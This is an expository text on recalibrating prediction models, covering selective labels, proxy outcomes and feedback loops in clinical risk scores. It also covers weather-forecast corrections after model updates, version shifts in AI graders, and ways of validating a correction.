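A platform can easily review extra posts, but a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve a risk score. Reweighting the existing cases based on past decisions is a poor substitute. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no cases of that kind with a known outcome to weight more heavily.

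Fixing one fault can also leave another in place. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) presents software that adjusts for mislabelled outcomes and applies it to a pretrial risk tool. The adjusted predictions could still be compared only with the outcomes of defendants the court had released.

One partial remedy is to compare lenient and strict decision-makers. If judges receive similar cases, the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges show what would have happened to some of those whom stricter judges detained. The comparison provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge detains.

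Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. The study uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and relies on expert guesses elsewhere. This covers patients whose outcomes are unknown, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to the original treatment decisions.

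Random audits are much easier for AI graders, because an expert can usually mark any answer. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that sends about 5% to 15% of answers to people. The method's results stayed valid when the simulated graders were biased, shared most of their errors, or all failed on the same 8% of cases. This validity comes from the random audits, and better graders only reduce the number of human labels needed.

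An audit can select some answers more often than others, as long as the site knows each answer's chance of selection. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by its stated confidence, then drew random samples from each group. The model's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels, estimates of it were typically off by 4.6 percentage points when each group supplied the same number of answers, but by 2.5 points when larger groups supplied more. The stated confidence did not need to be calibrated, because it was only used to sort the answers into groups.

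### When the record measures something else

Courts rarely know who committed a crime, so reoffending scores usually predict arrest instead. Hospitals often use billing codes to represent disease. Such stand-ins, or proxies, can be recorded perfectly and still be the wrong target.

Suppose that in each of two districts, 40% of defendants with the same score commit another offence within two years. Police arrest half of these reoffenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 10%. If each district recalibrates the score against its own arrests, defendants with the same true risk will get scores of 20% and 10%. Both scores will look calibrated, because the arrest data used to check them undercounts reoffending in the same way.

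The same thing can happen within a district. If a correction uses the defendant's neighbourhood, people from heavily policed areas will get higher scores for the same behaviour. A court could adjust for this if it knew what share of reoffenders the police arrest in each area, but arrest records don't contain that information. Surveys of crime victims can suggest how much crime goes unrecorded, but they can't show which defendants committed it.

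Billing codes create a similar problem when a hospital changes how it uses them. If staff begin coding sepsis more thoroughly, the recorded rate might rise from 4% to 6% even though patients are no sicker. An intercept shift would then raise a stated risk of 20% to about 28%. Before recalibrating, the hospital should have doctors review a random sample of records from before and after the change.

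In the ECG study, the proxy for a heart problem was a stent or bypass within 10 days, which depends on a doctor's decision to operate. The 30-day heart events were also a proxy. Schubert and colleagues point out that a missed heart problem may not cause an event within 30 days, and that some events have other causes. Unlike stents, these events could be recorded for patients who never had the invasive test.

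The choice of outcome made a large difference. Schubert and colleagues trained more models on Chinese patients who had all had the invasive test, then evaluated them on the patients in the first dataset who had not had it. Models trained to detect conditions that show up clearly on an ECG had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.31. A site can therefore do better with a narrower outcome that shows up in the model's inputs than with a broader one that seems more complete.

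If a better outcome isn't available, the site should at least name the score after what it predicts. A judge may treat a "20% risk of rearrest" differently from a "20% risk of reoffending".

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A medical alert is supposed to change the patient's outcome. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to its alerts with fluids and drugs, which prevent the drop in many patients. The model then appears to have overestimated their risk.

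Suppose patients with a score of 60% would fall ill 60% of the time under usual care, but an alert prompts treatment that cuts this to 30%. Patients with a score of 10% get no alert, and 10% of them fall ill. The calibration slope drops from 1 to 0.52, as it would if the model had been overconfident from the start.

A hospital that recalibrates on these records will lower the 60% scores to 30%. If its alert threshold is 40%, these patients will no longer trigger alerts, and 60% of them will fall ill. The next recalibration will restore the original scores, and the cycle will begin again.

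*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proves that repeatedly refitting a score can make it swing between two values in this way. If doctors respond more gradually, the score can instead settle at a point where it predicts its own effect.

A score that settles down after repeated refitting is not necessarily good for patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses patients whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors treat a share of these patients equal to the score. With the original score of 50%, they treat half, and 30% of all patients fall ill. After repeated refitting, the score settles at about 36%. It now matches the outcomes, but doctors treat fewer patients, and about 36% fall ill instead of 30%.

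In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. They set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining on patients whose care it had influenced. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if the hospital was already using a kidney injury model, so one tool can spoil the data for another.

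These results depend on assumptions about how often doctors follow the model and how well treatment works. Real cases are harder to interpret. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues cite a sepsis score that increasingly overestimated risk during the COVID pandemic. Either successful treatment or a change in the patients could explain this.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction can also cause the bad outcome it predicts. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%, so these patients don't receive it and die. When the hospital updates the model on the new records, the predicted chance of survival for similar patients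 falls to 0%.

Standard accuracy measures can make such a policy look successful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital decides to treat only the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit most.

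Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone was treated, 70% of the slow-growing group and 50% of the fast-growing group survived for six months. Under the new policy, survival in the fast-growing group drops to 30%. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened. Recalibration would then lower the fast-growing group's predicted survival to 30%, making the harmful policy seem even more justified.

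The researchers also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that they now follow a fixed threshold. Under those assumptions, a useful alert should become miscalibrated once doctors act on it.

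Whether to correct that miscalibration depends on how the hospital uses the score. A manager planning beds needs to know the risk under current care, including the effect of the alerts, so recalibrating on recent outcomes makes sense. A doctor deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know the risk if nobody acts, which recent outcomes no longer show. This problem mostly doesn't arise with AI grading, because a mark doesn't change the quality of the essay.

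### What would the remedies cost patients?

The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. The hospital fits the correction only to this group. In the alert example, 60% of held-out patients with a score of 60% would fall ill, so the correction would leave that score unchanged. But if the hospital held out 100 such patients, about 30 more of them would fall ill than if their doctors had seen the alerts.

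Using patients who were scored but not treated would not work, because doctors chose whom to treat, so the labels would come from a selected group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a hold-out set can still be the more ethical choice, since it limits harm to one group while a bad update affects everyone. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that total harm can grow more slowly than the population. A population eight times as large would have about four times the harm.

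Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, think that whether risk scores can ethically be withheld for some patients depends on how quickly those patients could come to harm. They compare Epic's sepsis model with SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners see SPARRA scores monthly and consider them alongside much other information, so withholding some would probably do little immediate harm. Withholding sepsis alerts could lead to deaths, and the researchers call it a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

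Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, which brings back the problem of selective labels. Holding out whole clinics or regions gives neighbours the same care but makes the quality of care depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues stress that doing nothing can also harm patients, by leaving an outdated score in use.

Randomly assigning the model to some hospitals or care teams also shows whether patients do better when doctors use the model, which van Amsterdam and colleagues consider more important than accuracy. However, Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

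A model can also predict the risk separately with and without treatment. In the alert example, it would predict 60% without treatment and 30% with it, so a doctor could see the likely benefit. This requires records of who received treatment and of everything that influenced both that decision and the outcome, or data from a randomised trial. Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may at least need to record when a model was in use, so later analysts know which outcomes it could have affected.

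For sepsis alerts, the safest time to collect labels is before the hospital turns the alerts on. Doctors have not yet seen the scores, so the outcomes reflect usual care, and no patient goes without alerts that others receive. But those labels become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

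## What happens when the underlying model is updated?

A correction removes the errors of one version of a model. If the developer then fixes some of those errors, the old correction removes them a second time. Suppose a weather model runs 2°C too warm at a station, so its correction subtracts 2°C. A new version runs only 0.5°C too warm. The model has improved, but its corrected forecasts have gone from unbiased to 1.5°C too cold.

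### The US weather model update of 2001

The US National Weather Service introduced new MOS equations for its global model in May 2000. A year later, its modelling centre planned to change how the model handled clouds and hurricanes. The changes were meant to improve the model's large-scale wind patterns and reduce false alarms for tropical storms.

*The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes* (Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll) describes how this affected the corrected forecasts. From March 2001 the centre ran the new version alongside the old one. The MOS developers applied their existing equations to both and compared the resulting forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature at about 330 sites, up to eight days ahead.

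In March, the corrected temperatures were about 2°F colder under the new version at most lead times, and they were less accurate. Rain and cloud forecasts did not get worse. When the MOS developers reported these results from their test of the correction, the modellers found a mistake in how the new version calculated snow albedo, the share of sunlight that snow reflects.

The modellers fixed the mistake in April and reran the new version for February. Its corrected temperatures were slightly more accurate overall, but a warm bias of about 1°F had become a cold bias of 0.5°F. In Alaska the cold bias was 1.5°F, and accuracy fell for forecasts beyond five days. A third test, from mid-April to mid-May, also showed a cold bias and some loss of accuracy. The Weather Service adopted the new version on May 16 anyway, because it considered the reduction in false hurricane alarms more important.

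Refitting the equations in the usual way would have taken one or two seasons of new data, and by then the model might have changed again. The developers instead tried adjusting the model's temperatures near the ground before putting them into the equations:

adjusted forecast = new forecast − (yesterday's forecast for today − today's analysis)

If yesterday's forecast for this morning was 50°F and the analysis shows 52°F, every forecast issued today goes up by 2°F. The developers refitted the equations to old data adjusted in the same way. In the spring test, this reduced the cold bias by about 1.5°F at all but the shortest lead times, and the forecasts stayed accurate and nearly unbiased through August. One day's error is a noisy estimate of the average error, so the method works only when the average error is large.

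### How much old data is worth keeping?

The equations' training data came from several versions of the model, so the developers checked whether mixing versions had caused the trouble. They applied three sets of equations to the new version's forecasts. The set fitted to data from 1992 to 1999 was the most accurate, and the set fitted to 1997–2000 was almost as good. The set fitted only to 1999 and 2000 was the least accurate, although its data were the most uniform.

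Erickson and colleagues concluded that a long, mixed record gives the most robust equations. Their test shows that a long record from several old versions is safer than a short record from one. But all three records ended before the new version existed, so the test did not compare either kind with data from the version in use.

In a German study, *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024) corrected forecasts at 170 stations from a weather model that had changed several times since 2010. One of their methods was EMOS, a regression that corrects the average and spread of an ensemble of forecasts. For EMOS, using only data since the last update, about 585 cases per station, did better in preliminary tests than using a longer record with version flags. A version flag is a predictor that equals 0 before an update and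 1 afterwards, so the regression can fit a different average error for each version.

Neural networks, by contrast, made slightly better forecasts when given longer records with version flags, even when those records spanned the replacement of the whole weather model in 2021.

The American and German results are compatible. The German EMOS equations had recent data from the right version, which the American ones lacked, and had few coefficients to fit. So 585 cases were probably enough, and older cases mostly added errors that the model no longer made. A neural network has far more parameters to fit and gains more from extra cases. It can also use a version flag to learn a different pattern of errors for each version, while in a simple regression the flag only shifts the average. Primo and colleagues did not test these explanations.

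Recent data can also be too scarce for EMOS. Primo and colleagues cite Lang and colleagues, who found that several years of data spanning model changes gave better EMOS forecasts than data from only the most recent days.

### Updateable MOS in Canada

When its weather model is updated, Canada's weather service gradually shifts its correction equations from the old version's data to the new version's. Its system, updateable MOS, stores running totals instead of individual cases. For example, fitting a line with one predictor requires only the number of cases and the totals of x, y, x², y² and xy. The system adds each day's data to these totals and keeps separate totals for each model version, so it can combine the versions' data with any weights. It refits the equations for almost 800 places about once a week.

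The temperature equations start using data from a new model version once there are 30 cases. Each new case counts for more than an old one, and old cases bring the sample up to the equivalent of about 300. Once there are 300 new cases, the old data are no longer used. Rain and wind need slightly more cases because their equations take longer to settle.

Suppose a station has 50 new cases and 600 old ones, and each new case has a weight of 1.6. If the total weight is 300, the new cases account for 80 and the old ones for the remaining 220, or about 0.37 each. The new cases are then 8% of the data but have 27% of the total weight.

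The system's first model change came in September 2001, when Canada introduced a new way of representing the land surface. A six-week parallel run had supplied about 35 cases from the new version, so the first equations after the change included some of its data.

Vallée and Wilson, in *Updateable Model Output Statistics*, tested the method at about 220 stations the following winter, comparing equations fitted only to old data with equations fitted to the blend. The blended equations put more cloud forecasts in the right category at every lead time (for example, 43.8% against 41.0% at nine hours). For temperature, the equations based on old data overcorrected a cold bias that the new model had partly removed.

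Weekly refitting also gave early evidence about the updated model. The equations used its surface temperature forecast more often than before the update, which suggested to Vallée and Wilson that the forecast had improved.

### Running the new model on past dates

A weather service can avoid most of the wait for new data by making reforecasts. It runs the new version from the conditions recorded on past dates and compares the forecasts with what was observed on the following days. This can provide years of training data before the new version goes into use.

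Vannitsem and colleagues call this the ideal solution but warn that it takes computing time that could go towards a better model, such as one with a finer grid. Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2020) report in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* that the US and European centres still produce hundreds of reforecasts a week.

A simple correction may not need many reforecasts, which are past forecasts rerun with the new model. Demaeyer and Vannitsem made small changes to the friction or cooling in a simplified model of the atmosphere. The old correction failed completely on the new version's forecasts, but about 20 reforecasts were enough to refit its two coefficients. Correcting forecasts for real weather stations would probably take more, because the simulation had perfect starting conditions. For rare events, Vannitsem and colleagues note that a long record of forecasts from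 several model versions may be more useful than a short set of reforecasts.

### When the model stays the same

Calibration can also drift without an update, as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. A hospital can refit its correction on a schedule, often using only data from the most recent months.

The medical studies above give mixed support for frequent updating. The intercept shift for London lung patients still worked for patients diagnosed in later years, so a correction can last for some time. Refitting the whole adolescent suicide score to each survey year's small sample did more harm than leaving it unchanged, but refitting is a much more demanding update than an intercept shift.

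The best window depends on how fast the truth is changing and how many labels arrive. Suppose the right intercept shift moves steadily by d each month, and one month of labels estimates it with a standard error of s. Data in a window of m months are m/2 months old on average, so

expected squared error = (d × m / 2)² + s² / m

The first term is the error from old data and the second is the error from having too few cases. A hospital that sees about four sepsis cases a month has an s of roughly 0.5. If the true odds rise by 3% a month, d is 0.03. The typical error in log-odds is then 0.35 with a two-month window, 0.21 with an eight-month window and 0.37 with a two-year window. With ten times as many patients, the best window would be about four months.

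The rate of change also varies, so no single window of past data stays best. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) tested corrections that gradually forget old data in electricity forecasts. The best memory length was much shorter during a lockdown than at other times. The paper's method combines corrections with several memory lengths and adjusts their weights according to their past errors. It had the lowest error in all four periods compared.

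Rolling windows are poorly suited to sudden updates. If a new version makes forecasts 2°F colder overnight, then after ten days a 30-day window will contain only ten days of new data, and a correction based on the average error will have removed a third of the shift. A site that knows the date of an update can give the new data more weight, as Canada does, or rerun the new version on old cases.

### New versions of AI graders

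AI vendors also replace their models, and a site may not control when a model it uses over the internet changes. Sunkavalli measured five version changes on the 977 Portuguese essays described earlier, which are marked from 0 to 1,000. In the table, a negative error means the grader marked too harshly on average. The last column shows the average error if a school applied the old version's correction to the new version's marks.

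| Version change | Old version's error | New version's error | New version with old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 |

Nova 2 Lite was much better than its predecessor and needed almost no correction. A school that kept adding the old correction of 148 marks would have raised the average error from 23 marks to 125. A school that switched to the newer Claude Sonnet would have seen marks fall by 133 points although its students wrote just as well as before.

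An update can change more than a grader's average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three AI graders score the same machine learning research proposals. They measured the average score change in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| Version change | Average change | Proposals replaced in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
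| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover was random, because the order of the proposals also changes when the same grader scores them twice. Updating Qwen added only 12 percentage points to the turnover from repeated scoring and mainly made the grader more lenient. Updating Gemma added 35 points.

Gemma's average score changed little because the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, and these large changes cancelled out. The new version may well be an improvement, since it also separated clean test proposals from flawed ones much better. But no formula can reliably convert the old scores into the new ones. For both Gemma and Qwen, even a straight line fitted to the full set of proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. A site that wants to compare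 old proposals with new ones therefore has to rescore the old ones with the new version.

The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. No correction can recover a ranking from identical scores, so Zhang and Yang advise against using such a version. The same version could still distinguish good from bad in code reviews, so the fault depended on the task.

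A small test set can also give an inaccurate estimate of how much strictness has changed. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 test proposals but 0.73 SD stricter on the larger set. The two versions placed 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff, and a conversion fitted to the 48 test proposals reduced this to 19%.

### Rescoring old cases

The AI equivalent of a reforecast is running the new model on stored inputs. A university can have a new AI grader mark old essays, compare the results with the teachers' marks it already has, and refit the correction. The teachers' marks remain valid because they don't depend on which AI grader is used.

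Rescoring is far cheaper than a weather reforecast. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of one call to a strong grader at about $0.0016, so rescoring 10,000 short answers would cost about $16.

In Sunkavalli's study, refitting the correction with 100 essays for each Claude Sonnet version removed the false 133-point decline on average. In 95% of simulated cases, the remaining error was at most 13 points. Detecting a change takes fewer essays than refitting the correction. If both versions mark the same 20 essays, differences in essay quality cancel, and the average change has a standard error of 10 to 23 points. This test would usually have caught four of the five version changes, but detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus would have taken about 100 essays.

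A site may not be able to run the old version later. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider classified it as a legacy model. A site that has kept the old version's scores can still compare them with the new version's.

Hospitals can rescore past patients too, as Wong and colleagues did when they ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients. But the recorded outcomes reflect any treatment that past alerts prompted, so the new version may appear to overestimate risk.

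To rescore cases fairly, a site has to keep more than the inputs and the final scores.

| What to store | Why the site will need it |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Later test results would give the new version information that was not available at the time |
| Raw scores as well as corrected ones | The site can't fit a new correction to scores that an old one has already changed |
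| Model version, prompt and settings | A change in any of them can alter the scores |
| Human labels or outcomes, with their dates and definitions | A new definition can look like a change in the model |
| Whether anyone saw or acted on the score | The response may have changed the outcome |

Weather services also plan for model updates. Erickson and colleagues describe how the US developers stored forecasts on a standard grid so that later changes in the model's resolution would affect the archive less.

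### Has the grader changed, or the system it grades?

If a chatbot's average mark falls, either the chatbot has got worse or the grader has become stricter. Li's method distinguishes these cases using a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. At regular intervals, the current grader marks one of these answers again. Since the answers and their human marks can't change, a lasting shift in the grader's marks on this set must come from the grader.

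The site also needs a test that stays reliable when run repeatedly. A common method compares the latest window of scores with earlier scores each time a new one arrives, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm per comparison. The overall risk grows with each comparison, and Li found that this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li instead keeps a running total that starts at 1 and, after each repeated mark, multiplies it by a number that averages 1 if the grader is unchanged. In that case, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the site checks it. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When a stricter prompt lowered the marks, the method correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs.

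A fixed set of labelled answers can't reveal every problem, because an unchanged grader can become less accurate when the answers it grades change. *PromptOps* (2026) describes this as a loss of agreement with human judgment caused by changes in users, policies or the cases themselves. Suppose a site has 200 labelled answers from a chatbot that wrote briefly and made obvious mistakes. A new chatbot replaces it and writes longer answers with subtler mistakes, which the grader misses. The grader's marks on the 200 old answers will stay the same, and a correction fitted to them will make the new chatbot look too good.

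The old labels are still correct, but they no longer represent the answers the site needs to grade. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh one. The fixed set shows what changed between versions, and labels on the fresh set show whether the grader still works on current answers.

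## How can a correction be validated?

A correction can make a model's scores worse at a site. In simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models were less well calibrated than the model left alone when the event rate stayed constant. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline for clinical models, repeats the advice to measure how well a model performs on the new data before updating it.

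A correction can add several kinds of error, and each has a safeguard.

| Error | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | A flexible curve follows chance patterns in a few labels | Test on cases that played no part in the fitting |
| Leakage | One patient's visits appear in both the fitting data and the test data | Keep each patient's cases together |
| Harm to a subgroup | Lowering every score makes a correctly scored group's risks too low | Check groups chosen in advance |
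| Shifted alert rate | The threshold stays the same, so alerts fall by two-thirds | Count alerts before and after, and reset the threshold if necessary |
| Worse decisions | Probabilities improve on average, but the wrong cases cross the threshold | Compare net benefit at the threshold in use |

### Separating fitting from testing

Suppose a hospital buys a score for the risk that a patient will deteriorate within two days. The hospital sees 500 patients a month, 8% of whom deteriorate. It fits an intercept shift to the first two months (1,000 patients, 80 of whom deteriorated) and tests it on the next two. Testing on later patients matches how the hospital will use the correction. A random split would mix the months and hide any change over time.

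If a patient's visits are divided between the data used to fit a correction and the data used to test it, a flexible correction can partly learn that patient's outcome and then get credit for predicting it. *Learning from drops* (Andueza, Villoslada-Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a guide to cancer blood tests, advises keeping all of a patient's samples in the same set. It also recommends recording each sample's laboratory batch, because differences between batches can reveal the outcome. For an AI grader, all the answers to one exam question should stay in the same set.

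The hospital should also choose its method before looking at the test results. If it tried ten independent corrections that made no real difference, the best of the ten would still look about 1.5 standard errors better than the original score.

A site with too few labels for a separate test period can use nested cross-validation. It divides the patients into five parts and sets one aside. It compares the candidate methods using only the other four parts, picks one and fits it, then tests the result on the part it set aside. It repeats this until each part has been set aside once. This tests the choice of method as well as the fit, so picking a method that did well by chance doesn't inflate the measured performance.

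### What should the corrected score beat?

In the hospital's first two months, the best intercept shift was −0.5, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.61. The table shows the results for the two test months. To keep the arithmetic simple, each patient has one of only three scores.

| Patients | Original score | Corrected score | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 5% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 200 | 20% | 13.2% | 12% |
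| 100 | 50% | 37.8% | 35% |

The corrected score needs to do better than both the original score and a prediction of the base rate for every patient. A more complicated correction should also do better than the intercept shift.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.068 | 0.245 |
| Corrected score | 0.064 | 0.233 |
| 8% for everyone | 0.074 | 0.279 |

The correction improved the Brier score by 0.0037, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.006, which excludes zero. Each Brier score has a larger margin of error, about 0.01, but both scores apply to the same patients, so most of the chance variation cancels when the hospital calculates the difference patient by patient. If some patients have several visits, the hospital should calculate the interval by resampling whole patients, because five visits by one person contain less information than five visits by different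 people.

Comparing a score with the constant base rate can change how good a published result looks. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a score for serious artery damage in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The score was tested on 443 children at a second Chinese hospital, 43 of whom had the damage, and it predicted about five times as many cases as occurred. An intercept shift raised the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 0.21 to 1.00 and improved the Brier score from 0.241 to 0.089. Predicting the hospital's base rate of 9.7% for every child would give a Brier score of 0.088, slightly better than the corrected score.

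However, giving every child the hospital's base rate of 9.7% would have produced a Brier score of 0.088. The recalibrated score was therefore no better than a constant on this measure. The researchers also fitted and tested the shift on the same children, which guarantees a ratio of 1.00. After the shift, the slope was still about 0.7 and the score still overstated risks above 20%.

### Why binned calibration error misleads

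A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted risk, so it can show where on the scale a correction fails. The curve is unreliable with few patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, drew 100 curves for a perfectly calibrated COVID model, each from 100 simulated patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed frequencies on the curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

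The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a curve to one number, but in small samples that number is too high. Suppose a site sorts 200 patients into ten groups of 20, and every patient has a true risk of about 8%. Even if the scores are perfect, the observed share in each group will differ from 8% by chance. ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so they don't cancel, and the average result is about 0.05. With 2,000 patients, it would be about 0.015. A site that compares its ECE with a larger hospital's could wrongly conclude that its own scores are worse.

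*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured this effect by drawing samples of different sizes from the same set of 771 language model answers. The average ECE was 0.263 for samples of 50 answers and 0.240 for samples of 500. ECE also varied more between the small samples, with a standard deviation of 0.038, compared with 0.008 for the large ones.

The choice of groups is a particular problem for AI graders, which tend to repeat a few confidence values such as 95% and 100%. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), using 20 groups instead of 10 changed GPT-5.2's ECE on a multiple-choice exam by about 13%.

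One remedy is to estimate how much of the measured error comes from chance and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that this made the estimate more accurate, particularly with few cases or many groups. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends the adjusted version for statistical tests, because tests based on the unadjusted version reject well-calibrated models too often.

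Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, prove that no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible relationship between scores and outcomes, however many cases it uses. Their alternative, which needs no groups, sorts the cases by score, subtracts each score from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If the scores are calibrated, the positive and negative products cancel on average. If every score is 0.10 too high, the average product is about 0.01, the square of the error.

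On average, this estimate never exceeds the true squared error. It can miss errors that change direction rapidly between neighbouring scores, but Chatterjee and Barber expect this to be rare. For a site with a few hundred labels, the difference in Brier score or log loss is still the easier test of whether a correction helps.

### Net benefit

An alert is useful if it catches enough true cases to justify the false alarms. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

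net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which the hospital thinks an alert becomes worthwhile. A threshold of 15% implies that a missed case is as bad as 5.7 false alarms (85/15). *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* reviewed 70 guidance papers and found that the recent ones recommend measures like this over plain accuracy, which ignores the consequences of each mistake.

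At a 15% threshold, the hospital's original score triggers alerts for the top two groups, while the corrected score triggers them only for the top one.

| Policy | Alerts per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 300 | 59 | 241 | 0.016 |
| Corrected score | 100 | 35 | 65 | 0.024 |
| Alert for everyone | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | −0.082 |
| Alert for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

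The gain of 0.007 is equivalent to seven extra correct alerts per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. The gain arises because only 12% of the middle group deteriorated, which is below the hospital's 15% threshold. But the corrected score also misses 24 deteriorating patients whom the original score flagged. If the doctors find that unacceptable, the 15% threshold does not reflect how they weigh missed patients against false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, both scores would flag the same 300 patients, and the correction would change only the probabilities that doctors see.

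Net benefit is also harder to measure than the Brier score. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.004 to +0.018, so 1,000 patients are enough to show that the probabilities improved but not that the decisions did. Many studies omit such intervals. *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives none for its model of death from septic shock, and therefore treats its net benefit results as exploratory.

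The Kawasaki score had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds between 7% and 22%. Above 22%, it was no better than treating no one. So a score can be useful for some decisions even when its Brier score is no better than that of a constant prediction.

### How many cases does a test need?

With 1,000 cases and 80 events, the standard-error formula given earlier for an intercept shift gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.23 at best for the calibration intercept. The hospital therefore knows the correct multiplier for the odds to within a factor of about 1.26. With 200 cases and 16 events, the margin is ±0.51, or a factor of 1.67. The hospital's shift of −0.5 would then have an interval from about −1.0 to 0, so the data could not rule out that the original score needed no correction.

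*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) gives an older rule of thumb of at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. The septic shock study had 250 deaths among 962 patients, but its AUROC was only 0.71, and its calibration slope of 0.83 still had a wide interval, from 0.59 to 1.11.

Riley and colleagues therefore calculate the sample size separately for each study. They estimate the base rate, the AUROC and the spread of scores, then decide how precisely they want to know each measure. They need the largest of the resulting sample sizes. For the COVID model, with a base rate of 43%, the results were as follows.

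| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold (standardised) | 0.20 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needed 949 patients. In simulations with that many, calibration curves mostly varied by 5 to 15 percentage points at a given predicted risk, compared with 20 to 25 points with the 233 patients that the 100-event rule implies. Narrowing the target for the slope to 0.20 would have required 2,137 patients and made the curves only slightly steadier.

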